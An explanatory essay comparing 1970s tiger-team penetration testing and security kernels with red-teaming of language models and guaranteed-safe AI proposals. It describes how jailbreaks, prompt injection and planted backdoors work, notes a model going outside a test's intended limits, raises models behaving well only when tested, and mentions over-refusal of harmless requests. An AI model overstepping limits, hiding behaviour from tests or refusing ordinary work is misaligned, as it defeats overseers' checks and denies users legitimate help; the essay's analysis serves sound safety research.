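# The penetrate-and-patch critique and the red-teaming of AI models

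## Tiger teams, security kernels and the red-teaming of AI models

In penetrate and patch, a team of authorised attackers breaks into a computer system, the maker repairs the holes they used, and the owner then treats the system as secure. In the 1970s, researchers working for the US Air Force argued that this procedure proves nothing about the holes nobody has found. They wanted security to rest on a small piece of hardware and software that engineers could check completely. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now do something that looks similar. They pay people to get a model to misbehave, change the model or the software around it, and cite the exercise as evidence that the model is safe to release. Whether the old argument also defeats that claim depends on how closely the two practices resemble each other.

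### Many users on one machine

In the early 1960s most computers processed jobs in batches. Users handed in punched cards or tape, the machine ran one program after another, and nobody could interact with a program while it ran (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). Secrets were fairly easy to keep under this arrangement. Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history of the Multics operating system, that the US military gave each secret application a whole computer or cleared the machine completely between jobs.

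Time-sharing ended that. A time-sharing system gives each user a slice of processor time in turn, switching so fast that, as Ware (1970) noted in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, users rarely notice they are getting only a fraction of the machine. By 1963 a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 people at once. Their programs and data shared main memory, and they worked at terminals out of one another's sight. Only the operating system, which schedules work and allocates memory, now kept their programs and data apart. The computer consultant Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, described the change as a loss of visible manual controls, replaced by intangible program controls.

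This was tolerable for a university. The armed forces, however, sort both documents and people into levels (confidential, secret, top secret), and users with different clearances wanted to use the same machine. In *Computer Security*, the Air Force officer Schell (1979) distinguished two ways of running a computer in this situation. In "dedicated mode", everyone who can reach the machine has clearance for everything on it. Guards and fences provide the protection, so no fault inside the computer can give a secret to the wrong person. In "multilevel mode", the computer itself must stop users from reading files above their clearance.

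The Air Force wanted multilevel operation because its existing arrangements were expensive. It bought separate machines for separate applications, ran classified work at night with the outside terminals disconnected, and cleared every user to the highest level on the system. The first volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) put the waste at about $100 million a year, based on the study panel's own estimate that such arrangements raised the cost of a system by around 40 per cent.

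Operating systems of the time had protections, but mainly against accidents, such as a faulty program overwriting another program's memory. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference in 1967 that this was not enough, because programs "must be considered to be hostile". Some commercial products stopped one program from writing to another's memory but not from reading it. In *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*, Weissman described one early attempt to serve users with different security clearances and remarked that no authority had yet certified a time-sharing system for such use.

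The Air Force tested how well the protections worked in practice by sending in tiger teams, authorised groups that try to break into a computer system. Schell served on several. His team worked as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the information and tried to reach the rest. In every case it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, the team obtained the password of every time-sharing user and left no trace. It also got into GCOS, a General Electric system that the Pentagon used for secret work, and into Multics, which had the best security design Schell had seen. Van Vleck reports that outside teams also took control of the Defense Intelligence Agency's own GCOS-based system from a remote terminal, in tests that ran from July 1971 to August 1972.

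Schell described only evaluations he had taken part in, so his account is not a survey. Still, someone had put these machines forward as safe enough for sensitive information, and Anderson's panel knew of no tiger team that had failed. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) wrote that the existing techniques for judging system software were primitive and relied mainly on penetration testing, which Schell thought could never show that a system was secure.

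### The reference monitor and the kernel

Schell commissioned the Anderson study in February 1972 and had the report by October. It recommended a development programme of about $8 million based on the reference monitor and the security kernel, two ideas that Schell himself had formulated, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run anything, and allows only what the program's user has permission to do. One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists the permitted actions, which may be read, write, execute or none. When a program requests access, the monitor looks up the matching cell.

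Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can grant himself anything. It must always be invoked, because any programs allowed to run with the checking switched off become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to complete examination. And it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it and be sure they have missed nothing. The claim to security depends on this last requirement, because the monitor keeps users apart and someone has to establish that it works in all cases, which nobody can do for a very large program.

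The panel used GCOS to show how a real system falls short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read a file or print a page. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement turned off, so the hardware did not check every access. If the supervisor itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The panel thought the successful break-ins were enough to show that it was not protected from tampering.

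A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor, though Anderson's own definition covered only the software. To build one, engineers move the functions that matter for security from the operating system into a single small program directly above the hardware. Everything else on the machine has to go through that program to access data. Only the kernel has to be correct, because users can't obtain a file it would withhold even if the rest of the operating system is full of mistakes or a hostile programmer wrote part of it.

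A security kernel could greatly reduce the amount of code that had to be verified. A demonstration kernel that the Mitre Corporation built for the Air Force had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, although later kernels were a good deal more complex. The most privileged layer of Multics in 1974 had about 44,000 lines of code, and Van Vleck says it mixed security functions with so much else that nobody could feasibly verify it. A small kernel also needs few authors, which makes it easier to guard against an insider who plants a secret entry point.

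The Air Force could judge a system's correctness against its rules for handling documents, which were older than the computer. Ware's task force had already put the basic rule in a form that a machine could apply: nobody reads a file above his own clearance. Anderson's panel wanted engineers to start from a formal model of such rules, prove the model secure, and then demonstrate at each stage of design that the system still matched it. The panel assumed that the system could reliably identify its users, that guards protected the buildings, that the communication lines were safe, and that the hardware worked.

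The panel also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break into a system under each alternative. The cost was less than $3,000 for an existing system, $8,000 once the owner had repaired all known flaws, and at least $100,000 after a partial rewrite. For a complete redesign, which would cost about $10 million per type of system, the panel's table gives "blocked" instead of an amount. The $3,000 estimate came from experience with penetration exercises, but "blocked" was a forecast, because nobody had yet built such a system.

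### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teams

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that a training procedure adjusts until the network predicts text well. It has no table of permissions, and with this training alone it will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. The developer therefore trains it further on example conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones, which shifts the weights towards similar replies. Usually the developer also has the model write several answers to the same request. People, or another AI model, judge which answer best fits the developer's guidelines, and further training makes answers of that kind more probable. After enough of this training, the model declines most requests that the guidelines rule out. However, this refusal is a learned tendency, stored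 in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and those weights still hold much of the knowledge needed for the withheld answers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker types it into the same box as everyone else, much as the tiger team logged in as an ordinary user. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though developers and testers differ on how many requests it must work on to count as universal. In prompt injection, a related problem, the model treats text in a web page or other data it reads as an instruction.

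Refusal training sometimes fails, so developers add other barriers. The term "safeguard" covers any measure against misuse, including refusal training, classifiers (separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs look for failures in a model or its safeguards. The name comes from military exercises in which a red side played the enemy, and computer security adopted it for work that descends from the tiger teams. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming grew out of security red-teaming and should rejoin it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which found that the two groups mostly worked separately. No cyber team in the review had attacked an AI component. All the AI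 teams had, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are part of an ordinary security test.

Others think that software and AI differ in kind and that each needs its own testers and its own channels for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the weakest route into a system, whatever kind of component it runs through. That is a good reason to test the whole system together, but whether repairing a model is anything like repairing a program is a separate question.

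Before release, a red team may include the developer's own staff, outside specialists, government testers and automated attackers. The developer gives them a version of the model and a list of harms to look for. If those harms include chemical or biological weapons, the team needs chemists or virologists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds alarming. The testers try to obtain prohibited output and report to the developer what worked and how serious it was. The developer then makes changes and may have the team test again before deciding whether to release the model. After release, the search continues, and any user can take part. Some developers pay for reports of new jailbreaks, and monitoring turns up others.

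The word "patch" covers quite different changes. In ordinary software, a patch is often a small change to the code where the mistake sits, but a failed refusal has no such place in a model. The developer can train the model further on examples that include the successful attacks and the proper refusals. This may also help against similar attacks, but it alters weights that the model uses for everything else, so the model may begin to refuse harmless requests, and the developer must test again to learn how far the repair reaches. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add or retrain a classifier that blocks such exchanges. The quickest repair is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes only a few sentences to write, but the model may fail to follow them just as it failed to refuse. None of these repairs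 reaches copies of a model whose weights the developer has already published.

Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work on images altered to fool image classifiers. AI differs from ordinary computing less than this suggests, because Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, also resists general repair. The industry responds by patching the particular exploits it knows and making attacks harder.

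The claims that developers draw from red-teaming vary in strength. The most modest is that testers found certain failures and the developer repaired them. Developers often report the share of attack prompts in a fixed set that drew a harmful answer, sometimes alongside the share for an earlier model. This figure describes only that set, and someone who designs an attack with knowledge of the defence may succeed far more often. Other claims describe effort, such as how many testers worked for how many hours without finding a universal jailbreak, or how many hours they took to find one. The strength of this evidence depends on who the testers were, as Anderson's panel had already observed of tiger teams.

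Red teams also supply evidence for claims about what a model can do, which have little to do with how well it resists attack. Experts switch off the safeguards and test whether the model could give real help to someone planning serious harm. If it could not, a jailbreak matters much less. The most ambitious claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers can argue for this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. That evidence includes the red team's findings and other material such as monitoring records and limits on access.

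## The view that red-teaming cannot support a claim of safety

Schell thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to break into, because as long as every tiger team succeeded within days, nobody could seriously maintain that the machines were secure. He expected more trouble later, when a team would fail and people would take its failure as proof of security. His 1979 article is partly advocacy, because he wanted to revive the security kernel programme he had managed, which the Air Force ordered to stop in August 1976. But it also contains a general argument against judging a system's security by attacking it.

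He wrote that an evaluator has two options. If the security controls follow from a precise design, he can analyse whether they do what the design requires. If they don't, he can only look for ways in, patch the ones he finds, and argue that there are no others because he knows of none. In principle he could support this argument by trying every possible program, but on any substantial computer the sun would burn out before he finished. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible for a language model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different sequences of a hundred words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, no team will ever try more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

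A lack of reported break-ins does not support a claim of safety either, because an attacker who finds an exploitable weakness has good reason to keep quiet about it. During the Second World War, the German command trusted its Enigma cipher machines because it knew of no way to defeat them, while the British were reading the messages. The Germans were puzzled that the Allies knew where German submarines were, but still did not conclude that the cipher had failed.

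### Six reasons, then and now

Schell also denied that each round of penetrate and patch made a system much safer, which might have justified the practice. He gave six reasons from experience, but they are observations about 1970s computers, so any of them could be untrue of language models.

Schell's Multics cases come from an evaluation he carried out with Paul Karger, another Air Force officer. Karger and Schell reprinted their 1974 report on it, with a commentary, in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues, without citing Schell, that developers who train models against jailbreaks are repeating an arms race already familiar in computer security. Because it is a position paper that argues by analogy, with examples from 2024 or earlier, it is more useful for understanding why patches fail than for judging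 how often they fail today.

Schell reported that new attackers found new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker will usually be someone new. He gave GCOS as an example of a system that never ran out of holes. After the tiger team broke into the Pentagon's copy, an organisation that handled intelligence data worked hard to repair basically the same system. The team got around the repairs and could also reach classified information on other computers in the network. The military then chose GCOS for a command and control system, under a contract that required multilevel security. The evaluators found so many deep flaws beyond practical repair that they called the machine "insecurable". Schell took part in all of these evaluations, so they show that further searching found more holes, but not necessarily that newcomers did.

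For AI there is better evidence that the choice of people matters. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some used hand-picked experts as attackers, some used crowds, and some used other language models. Paid crowdworkers, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so the harder kinds may have gone untested. Experts had more time (two of the exercises ran for six or seven months) and explored different risks. A developer can make use of these differences by bringing in unfamiliar teams until they stop finding anything. That result would be some evidence of safety, though it is also the situation that Schell feared.

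Repairing a system's flaws can introduce new ones. Honeywell, which made Multics, built a new version of the computer that corrected every implementation flaw the tiger team had reported. The team attacked it at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix and got in again, through a flaw that the corrections had created. Schell's explanation was that security holes come from oversights in a difficult design, rarely from stupidity, and that the people who repair the design face the same difficulty. A repair can also be too narrow. Karger and Schell describe one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that stopped a specific way of deceiving the system but left the general weakness in place.

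Williams-King and colleagues mainly object that jailbreak patches are too narrow, and they compare them to sticking plasters. In one of their examples, GPT-4o refused a request in each of two forms but answered it when the forms were combined. They suggest that the training examples covered both forms separately but never together. More generally, a model accepts far more kinds of input than any set of training examples can cover.

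Some patches to a model can open a new hole, as Honeywell's did. Further training has side effects and could weaken a refusal that used to work. Adding a classifier that can only block is safer in this respect, because if the developer changes nothing else, the new system cannot release an answer that the old one would have withheld. The classifier can still miss attacks, and a retrained classifier may miss some that its predecessor caught. Either kind of repair can also block harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues, for example, cite a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

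Attackers need no rare expertise. Most computer professionals of the time did not know how to break into the systems they used, because they had never tried. Yet the junior and inexperienced people whom Schell's superiors assigned to the task consistently succeeded. The Multics evaluation took less than half of one person's working time. Karger and Schell built a working attack in under five hours after discovering one flaw in the newer version. They demonstrated the result to Honeywell in September 1973, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

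Language models seem to make this worse, because attackers can write in ordinary language and don't need to know how to program. Williams-King and colleagues point to bloggers who maintained lists of working jailbreaks, and to one short phrase that they say defeated the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They also cite a comparison of nine attacks with four defences, which found the defences generally ineffective. Developers may have made attacks harder since then, but this would need to be measured.

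One difference between breaking into a computer system and jailbreaking a model favours the defender. An intruder who steals a password file can test whether the passwords work, but someone who gets a model to describe how to make a pathogen may have no way to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Using the answer may also take a lot of expertise, even though the jailbreak takes little.

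**More people can reach the system than its owner expects.** In 1979 military computers had commercial telephone connections, attackers could tap or intercept communication links, and every link to another machine brought in users whom the owner did not know. Schell's fallback for an untrustworthy computer was dedicated mode, which admitted only fully cleared users. The developer of a public chatbot cannot restrict access this way because its business is selling to strangers, although it can reserve some versions for vetted customers. Prompt injection adds to the exposure by allowing attacks from people who have no account.

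Attackers can practise elsewhere. Karger and Schell developed their break-ins on a Multics machine at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center before using them at MIT. At MIT they had to retype one program by hand, and a mistake in the retyping crashed the system. But the staff were not looking for intruders, and they had blamed a disk error when an earlier attempt caused a crash. Karger and Schell conclude that a monitoring system may get only one odd event to detect, and must react before a professional erases the evidence.

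This reason applies in full to models with published weights, since an attacker can run an exact copy in private for as long as he likes. It is weaker for a model kept on the developer's servers. The attacker can practise on a different model, and Williams-King and colleagues mention attacks that worked on a wide range of models, but he has no guarantee that his attack will carry over. Otherwise he has to practise on the real service, where the developer can log his attempts. The Multics team deleted its own traces from the audit record, but a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write something doesn't let the attacker alter the developer's logs.

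Planted flaws stay dormant until someone activates them. Schell considered planting them the most attractive method for a hostile attacker. His team inserted a trap door, a set of instructions that bypasses the normal security checks, into the manufacturer's master copy of Multics. It had fewer than 10 instructions, in a system of 100,000, and required a password. The manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

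Karger and Schell's later account describes two trap doors, which the 1979 article seems to treat as one. The first, on an older processor, needed a password and never reached customers. The team had made the second harmless, and Honeywell unwittingly delivered it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at its existence, yet nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. So a determined search could find a trap door that ordinary testing had missed. Karger and Schell call authorised hacking "utterly useless" against malicious software that stays inactive until it receives a key the testers do not have.

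An attacker can plant a similar backdoor in a neural network. Williams-King and colleagues add that, even without an attacker, a model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Some malicious software already does something similar. When analysts run it inside a simulated computer, it checks for signs of the simulation and does nothing harmful if it finds them. The paper's evidence that models do this is weaker. In its main example, OpenAI's o1-preview faced a hacking exercise that had failed to start, and got it running by going outside the intended limits of the test. This doesn't show that the model behaved better because it recognised the test. Still, whether or not an attacker is involved, testers will not see a failure that needs a trigger they never supply.

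Schell described the contest as an unequal game of wits, in which the designer has to find every hole and the enemy needs only one. With enough money, the designer of ordinary software can remove nearly all the bugs. Williams-King and colleagues quote 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines for average professional code, against 0.01 for a NASA program of 400,000 lines on which the agency spent about $30 million a year. A model's refusals are not written in lines of code, so its developer has no comparable bug rate to reduce. The developer has to hope that many jailbreaks share a few causes, and that training can remove those causes.

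### What 3,000 failed attacks can show

Red-team results are often numerical, so Schell's objection might seem not to apply to them. A developer could claim only that attacks rarely succeed, rather than that its model has no holes, and ordinary statistics can support a claim of that kind.

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a prohibited answer and never succeed. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown probability p of success. The probability of 3,000 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^3000. If p were 0.1 per cent, this would come to about 5 per cent. A larger p would make the clean record even less likely, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 0.1 per cent. (The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.0998 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer.)

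Even if 3,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent. Many people use a popular model, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 failed attempts are too few to show this. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

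This is the favourable case, because it assumes that attackers choose their inputs in the same way as the testers. Suppose that exactly one in a million phrasings of a request gets past the model's safeguards, and that this one works every time. Testers who pick 3,000 phrasings at random have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. If someone then finds it, perhaps by skill or by an automated search, and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed on every attempt. The testers calculated their bound correctly, but it applies only to phrasings picked at random, and these attackers are copying one that is known to work.

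The probability of failure therefore depends on both the model and how people choose what to type. Schell similarly complained about officials who put a single number on the threat to a computer. He said this could amount to treating a planned attack as a random incident.

The Multics evaluation contains a real case with numbers close to these. Karger and Schell wrote a program that checked the computer's protective hardware once a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. It cycled through 22 tests and attempted each between about 2,100 and 3,500 times. No component failed. This was quite good evidence about random breakdowns, which happen whether or not anyone is attacking the system. But while experimenting with the same program, Karger and Schell discovered that one precise arrangement of instructions made the hardware skip its access check altogether. Honeywell told them informally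 that an engineering change had introduced the error and that every site had received the change. Anyone who knew the arrangement could have bypassed the check at any time, even though no component had failed in the tests.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Testers may learn little more from three thousand variations on one idea than from a handful, and the crowdworkers Feffer and colleagues describe produced something similar when they kept returning to the same easy harms.

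If a developer tests a model on a sample of prompts that resemble what ordinary users type, the developer can estimate, with a valid margin of error, how often the model will give those users a harmful answer by accident. That estimate does not apply to people who are deliberately looking for prompts that produce harmful answers.

### Finding faults and certifying systems

Many red-teamers would reply that this argument attacks a claim they never made. Sinha and colleagues describe a red team as simulating an adversary to help the defenders, and it can do that without finding every fault. Karger and Schell also accept, in a footnote to their retrospective, that penetration testing can identify flaws for repair, and they mention that one of them works in an IBM laboratory that does it. But they deny that a team's failure to find flaws implies that there are none.

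Their own evaluation refuted a claim of security. Honeywell had declined an Air Force proposal to improve the security of Multics because it considered the system secure enough, and the break-ins showed that it was not. A single successful attack is enough to refute such a claim, however the testers chose their attacks. Feffer and colleagues likewise report that in all six of their cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed.

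This defence is sound as long as nobody uses the exercise to vouch for the system. According to Karger and Schell, Honeywell soon did so in a press release, saying that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. The Air Force had not certified Multics, and the evaluation had concluded that the system was not certifiably secure. A developer who reports that testers found certain jailbreaks, that it has repaired them, and that the model is therefore safe to release makes the same inference. The developer cannot then answer critics by saying that red-teaming was only meant to find faults.

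Feffer and colleagues mean this second use when they write of "security theater". They consider red-teaming valuable and want more of it, alongside other evaluations, but they object to presenting it as the answer to every worry about a model. They note that the 2023 US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition left open who should be on the team, which risks they should look for and what should happen to the results.

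All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared turned up problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The repairs may have been good enough, but outsiders could rarely judge, because the developers often gave few details of what they had changed, and only half of the exercises produced public examples of the harmful output. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend stopping a release, because of conflicts of interest, while outside testers usually lack the power to stop one. If a developer would have released the model whatever the testers found, red-teaming may still have made the model safer, but the fact that it was red-teamed is no evidence that it was safe enough.

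Does a red team's failure then count for nothing? Schell's argument does not quite establish that. He showed that nobody may infer from "we found no hole" that there is no hole, which leaves room for the failure of a capable team to be weak evidence of something. He even used such evidence himself. A tiger team had tried and failed to break into the laboratory security kernel of 1974, and he thought this interesting enough to mention "in passing". He could afford to treat it lightly because his case for the kernel rested on a mathematically verified design. (The match between that design and the running program rested more on careful engineering and extensive testing than on mathematics, so his alternative did not do without testing either.)

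Karger and Schell broke into Multics several times, but they still judged it fit for an environment in which it handled only secret and top secret material and every user was a cleared member of a fairly trustworthy group. They would not accept it for open use, with uncleared people on the same machine. The flaws were the same in both settings, but the restriction on who could get near the computer made the first one acceptable. A developer could make a similar argument for a model that it offers only to a small number of vetted customers, but not for one that anybody can use.

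## The view that proof should replace testing, and guaranteed-safe AI

Schell's remedy for penetrate and patch was a small mechanism that engineers could verify, so that security would no longer depend on the last tiger team's results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. In guaranteed-safe AI, a system acts only if a verifier can show that its behaviour satisfies a stated safety specification in a mathematical model of the world. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It is a position paper about a family of research programmes, and much of what it describes does not exist yet.

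Dalrymple and colleagues criticize red-teaming on grounds close to Schell's. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt how far a clean record can be trusted. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, that is good evidence of a low failure rate, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

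Dalrymple and colleagues would keep red-teaming as one of several cheaper methods, but above some level of risk they want developers to give a quantitative argument that their system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

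### The form of the guarantee

The world model describes what may happen next, given the state of the AI's surroundings and the action it takes. It can assign probabilities to the outcomes or, where these are unknown, just list the possible outcomes. A model for a self-driving car might include the possibility that a pedestrian steps off the kerb at any moment, without estimating how likely that is. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, such as journeys without a collision. The verifier calculates the probability that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification in that model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

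Write π for the AI's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed so far), m for the world model and φ for the specification. The guarantee then has this form:

P(φ holds, given m and π) ≥ 1 − ε

Under the world model, the system's behaviour meets the specification with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the largest risk of failure that people have agreed to accept. If the model leaves some probabilities open, this bound must hold whatever they turn out to be.

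A verifier can establish this without trying every case, just as a person can prove that two odd numbers always have an even sum without adding up every pair. Schell's objection that the sun would burn out before anyone finished an exhaustive test therefore does not apply to proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and a form of automated red-teaming at level 4. They want level 8 or higher, where the verifier produces a firm bound after finite computation. They rank world models and specifications in the same way. The weakest world models are assumptions implicit in the training data, while much stronger ones are derived by proof from the laws of physics. A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, since its bound holds only inside that model.

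The AI itself can remain a black box. The verifier may check only its outputs, which avoids the problem of verifying the network's weights.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had already made a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would apply proof to the AI, the chips it runs on and the machines it might use. Software would carry a proof that it meets a specification, an idea George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis, and powerful chips would run only software that has one. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check each requested action against formal rules before carrying it out.

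Suppose that terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under this proposal, the design program, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and the plan would fail at the first of these for which the terrorists could not provide one.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished software to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because networks look too messy to verify. A network would first learn how to do a task, and another AI would then extract what it had learned as code.

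They call this the only path to controllable AI and support the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

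The theorem establishes less than Tegmark and Omohundro need. It implies that a proof exists for any property that holds, but the proof might be far too long for anyone to find or write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. The theorem also applies to a formal description of the computer, and someone has to establish separately that the description is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro do have a good reason to want proofs, because an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs about safety but not a checked proof.

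### Comparison with the reference monitor

Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify, and all three requirements reappear in these proposals.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output. This corresponds to a monitor that is always invoked. They also allow a developer to prove a whole policy safe before using it. Individual actions then don't need to be checked, but someone must make sure that the policy being run is the one that was proved safe.

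Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how to contain the AI, while Tegmark and Omohundro say more about tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects interference and erases its cryptographic keys. They would let the AI write programs and proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs.

This proof-checker is the part that most resembles a security kernel. A proof can be very hard to find, but checking one is mechanical, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker with only 300 lines of code. If the AI makes a mistake in a proof, or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the faulty step. An untrusted AI can therefore do most of the work, just as a kernel could protect files on a machine whose other software was hostile.

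But the checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The specification and the world model also have to be right, and either could be much larger than the checker. In the 1970s, the military's rules for handling documents gave engineers an exact specification to prove systems against. A narrow device may have equally exact rules, but "harmful advice" from a chatbot is much harder to define.

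The world model has no real counterpart in the proposal by Anderson's panel, which asked for a formal model of the access rules. A kernel decides whether a user may read a file by comparing entries inside the computer, and it does not have to predict what the user will do afterwards. The panel relied on some assumptions about the outside world, such as guarded buildings and working hardware, but people could check most of these by ordinary means. A verifier that approves the actions of a DNA synthesiser or a power station has to rely on predictions of their physical effects, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the biology or engineering in the model.

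### A grid controller that checks each action

Suppose that an AI controls the batteries on a small electricity grid, charging them when power is cheap and discharging them when it is expensive. The specification requires the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next hour. Charging lowers the frequency and discharging raises it. (The numbers are invented, and a real grid has many more variables.)

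In the world model, the frequency changes each second by the amount the batteries contribute, plus a disturbance from customers and generators of at most 0.1 hertz in either direction. The model does not predict the disturbance within that limit. The grid also has a simple backup controller, which can move the frequency by up to 0.2 hertz a second.

Every second the AI proposes an action, and a checker calculates the frequency that action alone would produce. It approves the action only if the result is between 49.6 and 50.4 hertz, because then no disturbance in the model can push the frequency past the limits. If the frequency is 49.7 and the AI proposes a charge that would lower it by 0.05, the result is 49.65. The worst disturbance would bring that down to 49.55, so the checker approves the charge. A faster charge that lowered the frequency by 0.15 would give 49.55, which a disturbance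 could lower to 49.45. The checker rejects that charge, and the backup controller acts instead.

From anywhere within the limits, the backup needs to move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz to bring it back between 49.6 and 50.4. So a grid that starts the hour within the limits will still be within them a second later, and the same holds for every second after that. The frequency stays within the limits whatever the AI proposes, and nobody has to understand the AI to know this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper, describes this type of design, in which an advanced controller may operate only where a more conservative one could still recover.

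Nobody could do the proof by hand for a national grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests using neural certificates. A certificate could be a function that gives every state of the grid a number that never rises while the controller is running. If every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the grid can't reach one. An AI does the hard work of finding the function, and a small trusted checker confirms that it has the required property.

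So far ε is zero, because the model rules out disturbances above 0.1 hertz. Suppose engineers believe that the probability of a real disturbance exceeding this limit is at most one in a million in any second. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. For one hour, this lower bound is (1 − 0.000001)^3600, or about 99.64 per cent. For a year of 31,536,000 seconds, the bound is practically zero. The grid might still run well all year, but the guarantee would be worthless. To guarantee 99 per cent for a year, the engineers would need to know that the probability of a larger disturbance is below about one in three billion each second.

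The engineers would probably estimate that probability from records of past disturbances, so the guarantee would still rest on statistics. An attacker who could switch off thousands of electric heaters at once might deliberately cause a larger disturbance, and the historical rate would not apply to such an attack. The engineers could raise the limit in the model to cover it, but the checker would then have to reject more of the AI's actions, and the grid might need a stronger backup.

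### Is the model true?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised an early form of the main objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. He wrote that even if someone designed a provably safe AI based on current physics, the proof might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that present theories are very accurate in the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that the specification can forbid the system to leave those conditions. Biology and human behaviour are more of a problem, because no comparable theory of them exists.

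*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the objection with examples from engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the rest of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can guarantee that a car will not crash. Even structural engineers' calculations produce estimates rather than guarantees, which weakens the bridge precedent.

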